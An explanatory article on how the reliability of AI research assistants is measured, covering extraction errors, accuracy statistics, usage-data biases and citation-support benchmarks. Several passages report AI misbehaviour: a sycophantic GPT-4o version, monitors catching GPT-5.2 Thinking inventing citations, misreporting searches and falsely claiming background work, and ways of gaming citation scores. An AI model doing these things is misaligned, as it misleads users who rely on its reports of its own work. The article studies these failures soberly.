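# The reliability of AI research assistants in high-stakes work: what counts as evidence

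## What does an AI research assistant do, and where can its answers go wrong?

An AI research assistant searches for sources, reads them and writes an answer with citations. It is built on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce new text. Some assistants specialise in academic literature. Elicit, for example, finds papers on a research question and summarises them in a table. Others, known as deep research agents, run many searches on their own and return a long cited report. Doctors, policy analysts and economists may act on what these systems write, so it matters how often the answers are wrong, and in what way.

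The question "Do cash transfers keep girls in school?" can serve as a running example. A cash transfer is a payment to a poor household, sometimes on condition that the children attend class. People do ask these tools such questions. In *ImpactAI*, Linxi Wang (2026) describes a World Bank assistant for evidence on development programmes, and the sample questions include girls' school attendance and the effects of cash transfers.

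The question has also been well studied. *Relative Effectiveness of Conditional and Unconditional Cash Transfers for Schooling Outcomes* (Baird, Ferreira and colleagues, 2013) is a systematic review, a study that tries to find and assess all the research on a question by a stated method. Across its 35 studies, cash transfers raised enrolment with or without conditions, but had at best a small effect on learning. The odds of enrolment rose by 18–25% where programmes set no conditions or did not monitor them, and by 60% where they monitored attendance and penalised absence. These figures are for schoolchildren in general, so applying them to girls needs some care.

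### From question to cited answer

Tools divide the work differently, but most search, screen, extract, synthesise and cite, in roughly that order. Of the failures described below, those with a named source are real and the cash-transfer mistakes are fictional.

The search step turns a question into a list of candidate papers. In April 2022, Ought, the non-profit laboratory that first built Elicit, described how the tool did this. Elicit reduced the question to keywords, fetched titles and abstracts for the top 1,000 matches in the Semantic Scholar database, ranked them for relevance and kept eight. That design is no longer in use, but it shows how much a search can discard before anyone reads a paper.

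Deep research agents search in a loop. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent sends a query and gets back titles, addresses and short snippets. The agent may open a page, and then it searches again or stops. Suppose a trial in Zambia paid "bursaries" to girls' families, and its report never used the term "cash transfer". An agent tries three rewordings of "cash transfer", finds plenty of results and stops. It has missed the trial, and the finished answer gives no sign of the omission. The paper lists both causes of this miss among the failures it identifies, namely poorly targeted queries and stopping before gathering enough evidence.

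The assistant then screens the candidate papers against the review's criteria (right programme, right outcome, right kind of study) and keeps those that meet them. Systematic reviewers usually screen titles and abstracts first, then full texts. A relevant paper can be lost in the first pass. For example, the abstract of a trial of pensions for grandmothers might mention only household spending, while a table on page 19 shows that their granddaughters attended more school. A tool given only the abstract would reject the trial from a review of school attendance.

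Web-browsing agents make a similar mistake even without a formal screening step. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) traces a run in which the right answer was the Taj-ul-Masajid mosque. The search results included three of the four pages with the necessary evidence, but the agent instead went twice to a list of the largest mosques and answered "Faisal Mosque".

During extraction, the assistant records who took part in each remaining paper's study, what they received and how large the effect was. Numbers can be misread at this stage because their meaning depends on a label that may be in another column or on another page. The 60% above, for example, is a rise in odds, the ratio of children enrolled to children not enrolled. If enrolment is 80%, the odds are 80/20, or 4. A 60% rise makes them 6.4, which corresponds to an enrolment rate of 6.4/7.4, or about 86%. A tool that records "enrolment up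 60%" has copied the digits correctly but misreported a gain of six or seven children per hundred as a rise from 80 to 128 per hundred, which is impossible.

Omissions outnumber misreadings in the one detailed tally available. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* sorts 164 errors that o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, made on abstracts and articles. In 83 cases the model left out information that the source contained, in 49 it misunderstood the instructions or the text, and in 14 it invented data. Retnanto, Iddawela and Tan (2026), in *Automating Evidence Synthesis*, found that models working on economics papers struggled with data spread over several tables and failed to calculate effect sizes when a paper gave only raw figures.

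Synthesis combines the extracted results into a conclusion. Some tools do this only in prose. ImpactAI also converts the effects to a common scale and averages them with a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ from study to study. In the usual version, a study with effect *y* gets the weight *w* = 1/(*v* + *τ*²), where *v* is the study's sampling variance and *τ*² is the variance between studies. The average is the sum of *wy* across the studies divided by the sum of *w*.

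An extraction error carries through this formula into the result. The World Bank's page for the tool shows demonstration data in which eight studies have an average effect of 0.14. If the studies were weighted equally, recording one effect as 0.9 instead of 0.09 would raise the average to 0.24. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* warns that such errors may enter the pooled result unnoticed.

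An AI research assistant can report correct numbers and still overstate the conclusion. For example, it may have data on enrolment but write that cash transfers "improve girls' education". A minister who wants better exam results would wrongly read that as good news. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds and reviews evaluations of development programmes, the evidence shows that cash gets children to school but does not necessarily raise test scores. Yu and colleagues also describe cruder failures at this stage. An agent may rely on the sources it found first and ignore conflicting ones, or fill a gap in the evidence with what the model retained from training.

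Last, the tool attaches sources to its claims. A claim is a single statement that someone can check as true or false. Suppose the tool writes that programmes which enforce attendance have larger effects, and cites a trial that paid households without conditions. The claim is true, and the trial is real and on the same topic, but the trial did not test enforcement. This is a failure of citation support, which means whether the cited source backs up the claim. A fabricated reference is a citation to a work or web page that does not exist. Researchers have measured how often each error occurs.

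An answer can pass all these checks and still mislead. Suppose the tool finds a study of 60 girls in two villages, with no comparison group, in which attendance rose after the payments began. School fees ended the same year. The tool accurately reports the sample, the rise and the authors' conclusion, with a working link. Each claim about the study is true, but the study is nearly worthless as evidence that cash caused the rise. Elicit acknowledges on its help page that it summarises bad studies the same way as good ones, offering only imperfect signs of quality such as citation counts and sample size. ImpactAI addresses the problem by including only randomised trials, which decide by lot who receives a programme. Its database therefore leaves out sound studies of other kinds.

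Errors at one stage usually affect later ones. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 runs on 465 tasks, using three models from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in two agent frameworks. With suggestions from language models, human experts marked the steps where a mistaken or unsupported judgement affected the answer. About 68% of the runs contained at least one such step. Typically, the agent made an early guess and relied on it in later steps as if it were established. Many of the steps were searches, but these had a much lower error rate per step than deciding between candidates or writing the final answer.

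Of the runs that ended in a correct answer, 36.9% also contained such an error, so a correct answer is weak evidence of a sound process. When nobody knows the answer in advance, people can judge an answer only by the process that produced it.

The stage at which an assistant is most likely to fail also depends on the task. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) assigns each failed run to the earliest stage at which the error became unrecoverable. On BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, about 78% of failures came from a poor choice of search direction. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, the figure was around 6%, and failures were more concentrated in the final synthesis. A developer who improves an assistant's search because of its BrowseComp results may therefore do little for users whose questions resemble those in GAIA.

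### Counting the errors

To count errors, a tester needs a gold standard, a set of answers that people have checked and that the tester treats as correct. Suppose reviewers screen 1,000 search results on cash transfers and schooling and judge 40 relevant. A tool then screens the same results.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool kept | 36 | 54 | 90 |
| Tool rejected | 4 | 906 | 910 |
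| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity, is the share of relevant items that the tool kept, here 36 of 40, or 90%. Precision is the share of kept items that are relevant, here 36 of 90, or 40%. Specificity is the share of irrelevant items that the tool rejected, here 906 of 960, or 94%. Reviewers care most about recall at this stage because the four relevant papers the tool missed could change the conclusion, while the 54 irrelevant ones it kept will only take them an afternoon to check.

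Recall also depends on whether it is measured against all the relevant trials that exist or only those the search found. If 50 relevant trials exist, the search finds 40, and screening keeps 36 of those, recall is 90% for screening alone but 72% for the two stages together.

Precision and recall also apply to claims. If 45 of the 50 claims in a report are correct, its precision is 90%. Recall measures how many of the findings that belong in the report are included. A developer can accept lower recall to get higher precision, or the reverse. According to its help page, Elicit would rather its tool gave no answer than a wrong one, a policy that favours precision and loses some recall.

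Some of what a test counts as a tool's errors are actually errors in the gold standard. For *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, the standard was the work of two or more human reviewers, and the researchers went back to the original publications and corrected it where the human data was wrong. Retnanto and colleagues found that their human coders had often applied rules that were not in the coding manual, so a model that followed the manual could be marked wrong. In literature search, testers often use the reference list of a published paper as the standard. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) reports that such lists scored well below the top AI-ranked results for relevance to the paper's topic.

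### When errors matter most

*High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) defines a decision as high-stakes if it could lead to a large loss and would be hard to reverse. It adds that people learn little from such decisions because they get little feedback. For research assistants, the lack of feedback matters as much as the other two properties, so work counts as high-stakes when errors do serious harm, are hard to notice or are hard to reverse.

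A government that wrongly concludes that attendance conditions are essential may hire inspectors and cut off families whose daughters miss class. The mistake will be hard to notice, because the government will never see enrolment under the policy it rejected. Some types of error are also easier to catch than others. A reader can catch a bad citation by opening the source and a misread number by checking the table, but catching a missed trial requires another search.

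How people use an assistant's output matters as much as the subject. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft from the US drug regulator, rates the risk of an AI model by how much its output contributes to a decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. In one example, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose of a drug with a life-threatening side effect, and the risk is high. In another, a model checks how full vials are, but staff also measure a sample from every batch, so the risk is medium even though a wrong decision would still be serious. The guidance concerns drugs, but the same reasoning applies to research assistants. An analyst who uses an assistant to build a reading list and then reads the papers runs less risk than one who pastes the assistant's conclusion into a budget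 memo.

### A reliability statement that a test could refute

"This tool is reliable" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies the version, the tasks, how the tool is used, and the maximum rate of errors of a given severity. In the running example, the claim might be that version 4.1 leaves a major error in at most 2% of the enrolment effects it extracts from published randomised trials of cash transfers, when a researcher compares each number with its source passage. The claim would also need to define a major error, for instance as one large enough to change the review's conclusion.

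The rate then determines how many effects to check. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of finding no major error in *n* randomly chosen effects would be 0.98 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% at *n* = 149. A tester who checks 149 effects and finds no major errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%. If the sample contains one major error, the same claim requires 236 effects. Twenty spot checks without an error are weak evidence, because a tool that gets one value in ten wrong will pass them about 12% of the time. Errors also tend to cluster within papers, so 149 effects from ten papers provide less evidence than 149 effects from 149 papers.

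Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, has put limits of this kind into practice. The protocol *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* sets out a comparison of AI tools with human-only work, separately for screening and extraction. In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng gives the rules for dropping a tool. An extraction tool is dropped if more than 3% of its output contains major errors, or if even the lower end of the uncertainty range is above 2%. A screening tool is dropped if its sensitivity falls below 80%, or if even the upper end of the range is below 95%. A community survey and expert advice informed these numbers, and Flemyng says the field has no agreement on what counts as "good enough". Other reviewers could defend other limits, as long as they choose them before seeing the results.

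Trust is warranted only for the uses that such a statement covers. The FDA draft likewise defines credibility as trust in a model's performance for a particular context of use. A statement can cover less than it seems to. In mid-2026 Elicit advertised 96% accuracy in extracting methods, participants and interventions, but that list does not include results, which the cash-transfer question depends on. New evidence is also needed when the software is updated, when users change how they work, such as by skipping the check against the source passage, or when they apply the tool to a new field. Elicit warns on its help page that the tool works better in some fields than others, and that the company has concentrated on empirical research such as randomised trials in social science and biomedicine.

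## What does "about 90% accurate" tell a user?

In April 2022 Ought advised people to think of Elicit's output as "around 80-90% accurate, definitely not 100% accurate". By May 2025 the FAQ on Elicit's home page gave a rule of thumb that around 90% of the information a user sees is accurate. Neither statement came with a method, so readers could not tell what counted as one item, how many items anyone had checked, which fields they came from, or whether a misspelt author's name was weighted the same as a drug dose ten times too high.

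The makers offered these numbers as a warning, and they are sensible for that purpose. Ought put its estimate in a list of limitations, beside an admission that it launched features "uncomfortably beta", and told users to check every row against the abstract or full text. Elicit later also advised users to check the work closely. Both said the tool suited some fields better than others. In 2025 Elicit named biomedicine and machine learning as good fits, and theoretical work and simple look-ups, such as last year's car sales in Malaysia, as poor ones. Someone who believes that one item in ten is wrong will check before quoting anything, so it hardly matters to them whether the true share is 6% or 14%.

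Ought's figure of about 90% is an estimate, which matters when people repeat it as a finding. UBC Wiki, a reference site at the University of British Columbia, warns that Elicit "may produce around 10% inaccuracies", which sounds like a test result. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, guessed roughly 70% accuracy and called it a ballpark because he knew of no study. Both guesses could be right, because Tay was judging the short written answer that Elicit composed from its top four papers, while Ought's estimate covered everything the tool generated.

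Elicit's two official accuracy figures, "80-90%" in 2022 and "around 90%" in 2025, do not show a trend. In 2022 Elicit used versions of GPT-3 and worked mainly from the abstracts of eight papers. By 2025 it read the full text where available and wrote whole reports. The new figure could reflect a better tool, or just a decision to give a single number instead of a range.

Ought checked Elicit's answers in 2022 by letting users rate them thumbs up or thumbs down, having contractors evaluate them, and having its own staff use the tool for research. The contractors' scores could have supported a percentage, but Ought did not include them with its estimate. By November 2026, Elicit had removed the percentage from its limitations page and pointed readers to its blog, which reports that Elicit scored 94% against 128 vetted answers in one evaluation of data extraction.

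### Ninety per cent of what?

Suppose a report on cash transfers contains 20 claims, and each has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.9 to the power 20, or about 12%, so about one such report in eight would have no errors. A minister's adviser who took "90% accurate" to describe whole reports would expect nine in ten. If each claim had a 99% chance of being right, the chance that the whole report was right would be about 82%.

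Errors are rarely independent, because an agent that guesses wrong early tends to build on that guess. In 100 reports of 20 claims each, 90% accuracy means that 200 of the 2,000 claims are wrong. If all 200 errors fall in the same ten reports, every claim in those ten is wrong and the other 90 reports are perfect. If each report has exactly two errors, none is perfect. So when 90% of claims are accurate, anywhere from zero to 90% of the reports could be free of errors.

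How a user should check a report also depends on how errors are distributed across reports. Suppose each report makes 20 claims, and most reports are clean but half the claims in a bad one are wrong. Checking three claims at random then catches a bad report about 90% of the time. If every report instead has two errors, checking three claims misses both 72% of the time, and the user has to check nearly every claim.

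The choice of unit has also affected how much improvement published results show. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, compares it with GPT-5.4 on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. The new model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. For example, if a hypothetical model makes ten claims per answer and gets 10% of them wrong, about 65% of its answers contain an error. If its successor gets only 8% wrong but makes 12 claims per answer, about 63% of its answers contain an error. The successor is noticeably better for someone who checks single facts, but barely better for someone who needs the whole answer to be right.

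Accuracy also depends on how declined questions are counted. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, for two small models without web access. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly, and gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have chosen o4-mini, but it answered 75% wrongly, against 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined far more often.

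Even "the information you see" is ambiguous. Elicit's table put text from a language model next to titles, authors and citation counts from a database. If a tester includes the database fields, the percentage goes up even though the summaries are no better. Trials that the search missed don't count against the figure.

### What users notice and what they report

A developer with thousands of users can also collect usage-based statistics, which are reliability figures drawn from people's real work with the assistant. Examples are ratings, complaints, the share of people who come back, surveys, and a sample of live questions that someone scores afterwards. These figures are inexpensive to collect, but in all of them except the scored sample, errors count only if the user notices them.

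Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them are wrong, and users notice 20 of the errors but report only two. A developer who relied on those reports would estimate an error rate of 0.2%, when the true rate is 10%.

The developer can't reliably estimate errors by multiplying complaints by fifty, because the ratio of errors to complaints changes. Suppose the next version writes more fluently and gets 150 answers wrong, but users notice only one wrong answer in 15. They notice ten errors and make one complaint, so complaints have halved while errors have risen by half. The ratio also varies with the user. A health economist will catch a mistake in her own literature that a student would miss, so the field with the most expert users may produce the most complaints even if another field has more errors. People also report answers that were right. If users object to just 1% of the current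 version's 900 correct answers, they add nine mistaken complaints, for a total of 11.

In *GPT-5 Is Making Huge Factual Errors, Users Say*, Al-Sibai describes a September 2025 complaint from a Reddit user who caught GPT-5 giving badly wrong figures for gross domestic product, then wondered how often they had accepted a wrong answer without checking. One anecdote is not evidence of an error rate. The user asked the right question, but complaints cannot answer it.

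Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also skewed because people like answers that please them. An analyst who already believes in attendance conditions asks why they work so well, gets three confident paragraphs in agreement, and presses thumbs up. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o because it had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. A developer who judged such a model by its ratings might well conclude that it had improved.

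Retention has the same weakness, and users who leave also stop supplying evidence about the tool. By August 2022 more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit, and about 10,000 used it each month. The rest may have finished their literature reviews, or they may have found a wrong answer and left. Either way, they no longer rate answers, file complaints or show up in a sample of this month's questions. The remaining users are disproportionately people for whom the tool works or who haven't noticed that it doesn't.

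Surveys of time saved are weaker still as evidence of reliability. In 2025 Elicit advertised that its users "save up to 5 hours per week". According to the footnote, 10% of respondents to a user survey said that they saved five hours or more. Five hours was therefore the least that the top tenth reported, and the advertised claim includes no figure for the typical user. Even an honest average would partly reflect how little users checked the output, because skipping the checks is the quickest way to save time. If two users get the same faulty table, the one who spends an afternoon correcting it will report the smaller saving.

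### When every field improves and the overall figure falls

Even if a developer can score every answer perfectly, the overall figure can mislead because it depends on the domain mix, which is the share of questions from each field. In the fictional example below, an assistant answers questions in two fields and then gets an upgrade.

| | Accuracy in biomedicine | Accuracy in economics | Share of questions in economics | Overall accuracy |
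|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 95% | 65% | 10% | 92% |
| After the upgrade | 96% | 70% | 40% | 85.6% |

Overall accuracy is 92% before the upgrade (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 65%) and 85.6% after it (0.6 × 96% + 0.4 × 70%). The tool has improved in both fields, but its overall accuracy has dropped by more than six points. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the pooled data.

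The developer can separate the effect of the upgrade from the effect of the new mix of questions by holding the mix fixed. On the old mix, the upgraded tool would score 93.4%, a gain of 1.4 points. The move to more economics questions, which reflects a change in who is using the tool, then lowers the score by 7.8 points. A dashboard with only the overall score shows a drop of 6.4 points, and a manager who sees it might cancel the upgrade even though it improved the tool.

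The upgrade may well have changed the mix, because economists heard that the tool had got better at economics and more of them started using it. The opposite is just as easy to imagine and more flattering to the developer. If half of the economics questions put to the original tool, with its accuracy rates of 95% and 65%, disappear because disappointed economists have stopped asking, overall accuracy rises from 92% to 93.4% without any change to the tool. The real improvement would have produced the same figure on the old mix.

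An assistant's accuracy on users' questions can change even when the tool does not, because users change what they ask. Once they learn that it is good at finding trials and poor at theory, they stop asking it about theory. Elicit encouraged this by telling users what the tool was bad at. That was good advice, but it means that the questions users ask under-represent the tool's weaknesses. Growing trust can have the opposite effect, as people who began with simple look-ups start handing over whole reviews.

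The overall figure can be wrong for an individual user. An economist who reads "92%" before the upgrade gets 65% in economics. Reporting accuracy separately for each field would help, but each field needs enough test questions to make its figure meaningful. Users can also run a small test of their own. Elicit suggests on its help pages that they try the tool on a random subset of an ongoing project and, when it disagrees with human reviewers, find out which is right. The result applies only to that project and that version of the tool, but those are the ones the user cares about.

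### An error rate from live traffic

The best usage-based figures come from developers scoring every answer to a sample of real questions, or questions chosen to resemble them, rather than relying on user complaints. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 in August 2025. ChatGPT is a general chatbot that can search the web, so the result is not specific to research assistants, but few developers have published comparable results in as much detail.

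OpenAI had the models answer prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. An automated judge, a language model that scores another system's answers, then used the web to check their answers for major and minor factual errors. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows the results. It includes GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now outdated, for comparison.

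| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with at least one major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

By OpenAI's count, gpt-5-main was "about 90% accurate" on two measures, with 90.4% of its claims correct and 88.4% of its responses free of major errors. These figures measure different things and are close only by coincidence. With 5.9 correct claims per response and 9.6% of claims wrong, the model made about 6.5 claims per response. If every response had that many claims and errors were independent, about 48% of responses would contain at least one error. OpenAI found a major error in 11.6%. Either most of the errors were minor or they clustered in a few responses, and nobody can tell which from the published numbers.

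This method counts an error whether or not the user noticed it, which avoids the worst problem with complaints. It also separates major errors from minor ones and shows whether a model scored well by making fewer claims. But the judge agreed with human checkers on only 75% of claims, though OpenAI's inspection of the disagreements suggested that the judge tended to catch more errors than the people did. Because the judge checks only the claims in an answer, it cannot count findings that the answer left out. The questions are also whatever ChatGPT users happened to ask. OpenAI lists writing, coding and health among the most common uses, so requests like a policy analyst's for a synthesis of 35 trials are probably a small part of the sample.

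Measured accuracy depends heavily on the choice of questions. OpenAI reported in a single document that gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of SimpleQA questions wrongly without web access, and that 4.5% of its claims were wrong on prompts resembling live prompts. The figures do not conflict, because SimpleQA is harder and the model could not look up answers. But anyone who quotes one figure without describing the test conditions could be off by a factor of nine.

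In December 2025 OpenAI partly addressed the domain problem. For its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, OpenAI used a classifier to pick out prompts in five areas: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and news. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had an error rate below 1% in each area. That is a strong result for a tax adviser, but it is less useful to a doctor because the list doesn't include medicine. Climate science and economics are also missing.

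The same release shows how hard it is to compare such figures over time. According to Aigazine, a website that reported the values in OpenAI's charts, GPT-5.2 Thinking made errors in 0.8% of claims, and 5.8% of its responses had a major error. For GPT-5 Thinking, the site gives 1.1% and 7.3%. Four months earlier, OpenAI had published 4.5% and 4.8% for a model of that name. The claim-level error rate had therefore fallen by about three-quarters while the response-level rate had risen by about half. The prompts, the judge or the way it split answers into claims had probably changed, since a change in the model alone is unlikely to have moved the two rates in opposite directions. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from the figures at launch.

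The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025), which relays a report by Mashable, gives the model an average hallucination rate of 10.9%, and a lower one with browsing enabled. A hallucination here is a factual error that the model presents as true. So within days of the launch, a user could have read that GPT-5.2 Thinking was wrong 0.8%, 5.8% or 10.9% of the time.

In 2026 OpenAI tested for factual errors differently. For GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-6 Astra in September, it used conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that these cases are especially error-prone and warns against reading the results as error rates in ordinary use. It reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in late October for GPT-6.1 Terra, still has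 a section on cases flagged by users.

That test is useful for checking whether a new model repeats old mistakes, which is what OpenAI measures for Astra. But like complaints, the test set leaves out errors that no user noticed. The comparison may also favor the new model. If the flagged conversations come mostly from one older model, they are a selection of that model's failures, so a successor with different weaknesses will look better on them even if it makes just as many mistakes elsewhere.

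OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra, by contrast, did give a single hallucination rate, but the figure changed twice. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement from 3 September. The early copies gave 4.2%, a copy from about two hours later gave 2%, and by the following evening the figure was back at 4.2%. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. That is a fair description of benchmarks, but a few percentage points is about as large as the 4.2% rate itself.

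Whether 4.2% and 2% really differ depends on the number of test items. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, pointed out that the system card doesn't give that number. With 500 items, 4.2% would be 21 errors, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.8% to 6.3%. That overlaps with the interval for 2%, which would run from about 1.1% to 3.6%. With 5,000 items, the intervals would be well apart, and the change would need an explanation.

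Models also change faster than statistics about them can accumulate. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared in November 2026. Versions 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6, 6 and 6.1 came in between, so there was a new version roughly every two months. The same name can also refer to different models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), ChatGPT got a new GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, while Codex, the company's coding tool, still ran the one from July. With GPT-5, OpenAI also kept retraining the router, which decides which model answers a question, based partly on which responses users preferred. Ought was updating Elicit every week in 2022. A satisfaction score averaged over three months may therefore combine ratings of several systems, some of which no longer exist.

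### What usage data do well

Most of these difficulties concern estimating how high an error rate is. Usage data are much more useful for learning what people ask and where a tool fails in ways its developer did not expect. A team writing its own test questions might never imagine that a user would paste in half a budget memo and ask which of the cited trials support paragraph three. Knowing the real mix of questions also lets the developer choose test questions field by field and weight the results for a ministry that asks mostly about education.

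Live data can help check an offline test, as it did in OpenAI's work on sycophancy. After the problems with GPT-4o, OpenAI built an offline test from messages that resembled real traffic. The sycophancy score, where lower is better, fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, a drop of 64%. OpenAI then compared random samples of responses from early live trials of the two models. Sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These live figures were preliminary, but they were close enough to the offline result to suggest that the test reflected behaviour in real use.

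Monitoring live traffic also reveals misconduct that an ordinary accuracy test would miss. OpenAI ran monitors over large samples of traffic from pre-release trials of GPT-5.2 Thinking. The monitors classed the model as deceptive 1.6% of the time, a category that included inventing citations, misreporting what a search had returned, and claiming to work in the background when it was not. For a user, a research assistant's false claim to have checked a source is arguably worse than a wrong number, because it removes the user's reason to check the source themselves.

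Such monitoring is also error-prone. The monitors flagged more fabricated facts from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that its process for removing personal details was causing false alarms. OpenAI also replays old conversations with a new model to estimate how often it will break the rules on harmful content. These estimates drift as traffic changes and are sometimes badly biased. In earlier research, OpenAI found that the method could predict whether a new model would bring a very large increase in bad behaviour, so it can serve as an alarm. But a developer who wants to tell a 2% error rate from a 4% one needs a test with a known number of fixed questions and answers that someone has checked.

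## Do the cited sources exist and say what is claimed?

Readers who don't know the right answer can't mark an answer wrong, but they can still open the sources and check its citations. A cited source has to exist, be on the topic, and support the claim, and each of these tests is harder than the last.

In a fictional example, an assistant writes that monthly payments raised girls' school attendance by 12% in rural Malawi, and links to a trial. Software can tell within seconds whether the link opens. The title and abstract show whether the paper is about cash transfers and schooling. To check that the paper supports the claim, someone has to find the 12% figure and confirm that it describes girls rather than all children, and attendance rather than enrolment.

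*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes nine categories of error in which a real source fails to support the sentence that cites it. A changed number or a reversed finding is fairly easy to spot. It is harder to notice that a result about one group has been applied to everyone, or that the source supports only part of the sentence. Human authors make these mistakes too. A review cited in the paper put the rate of such errors in medical papers at 25.4%, with major errors at 11.9%.

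### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defines two numbers for ALCE, a benchmark that scores cited answers automatically. Together, they can summarize how well a whole answer's citations support it.

Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. ALCE treats each sentence as a statement, joins the passages the sentence cites, and uses a language model to decide whether the statement follows from them. A statement without a citation scores zero. Despite its name, citation recall does not measure how much of the relevant literature the tool found.

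Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute support. A citation counts only if its statement is fully supported and the citation is not "irrelevant". ALCE calls a citation irrelevant if it cannot support the statement alone and the other citations support the statement just as well without it.

Here is a fictional answer with ten statements and twelve citations.

| Statements | Citations | Statements fully supported | Citations that count |
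|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | One each, and it supports the statement | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | Two, each sufficient alone | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| 5 | Two, each covering a different half | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| 6 | Two sufficient alone, one off the point | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| 7 and 8 | One each, covering half the statement at most | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 9 and 10 | None | 0 of 2 | – |
| Total | 12 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 12 |

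Citation recall is 60% and citation precision is 75%. Statements 7 to 10 have the same effect on recall, but a reader might see them differently, because a bad citation gives false reassurance, while a missing one at least lets the reader know to look elsewhere.

A tool can also improve both scores without supporting its statements any better. Deleting the citations on statements 7 and 8 raises precision to 90%, and deleting statements 7 to 10 raises recall to 100%. Gao and colleagues found that copying out the top search result and citing it earned almost perfect citation scores, so ALCE also scores fluency and correctness.

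Precision scores also depend on the exact rule. Suppose two sources cover the same half of a statement and a third covers the other half. ALCE counts both overlapping sources as irrelevant, because the statement is still fully supported if either one is removed. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined citation recall and precision shortly before ALCE and used human judges. Under its rule, all three sources would count. It tested four search engines of the time, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, and found citation recall of 51.5% and precision of 74.5%. On ALCE's open-ended questions, even the best models lacked full support about half the time. Both sets of results date from 2023 and are now outdated.

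### Working links and unsupported claims

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) reports a more recent test that covers all three levels. The team, from the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, built deep research agents on 14 language models and drew questions from a pool of 130. The models' success rates are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which is impossible with 130 questions, so each model may have answered only about 30.

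A program split each report into sentences, paired every sentence with its citations and fetched the cited pages. A link passed if the page loaded. An automated judge then checked whether the page was on the sentence's topic and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. A citation failed this fact check if the page contradicted the facts, did not contain them or left the judge uncertain. The table shows six of the models.

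| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Passes fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For the 11 models from the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google product lines, links worked more than 94% of the time and relevance exceeded 80%, but only 39–77% of citations passed the fact check. The lowest score overall was 24%, for the open-weight model OSS-120B. Newer models were not reliably better. Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. All of these models now have successors, so the scores are a poor guide to how often today's assistants fail, but they show that a working link to a relevant source is weak evidence that the source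 supports the claim.

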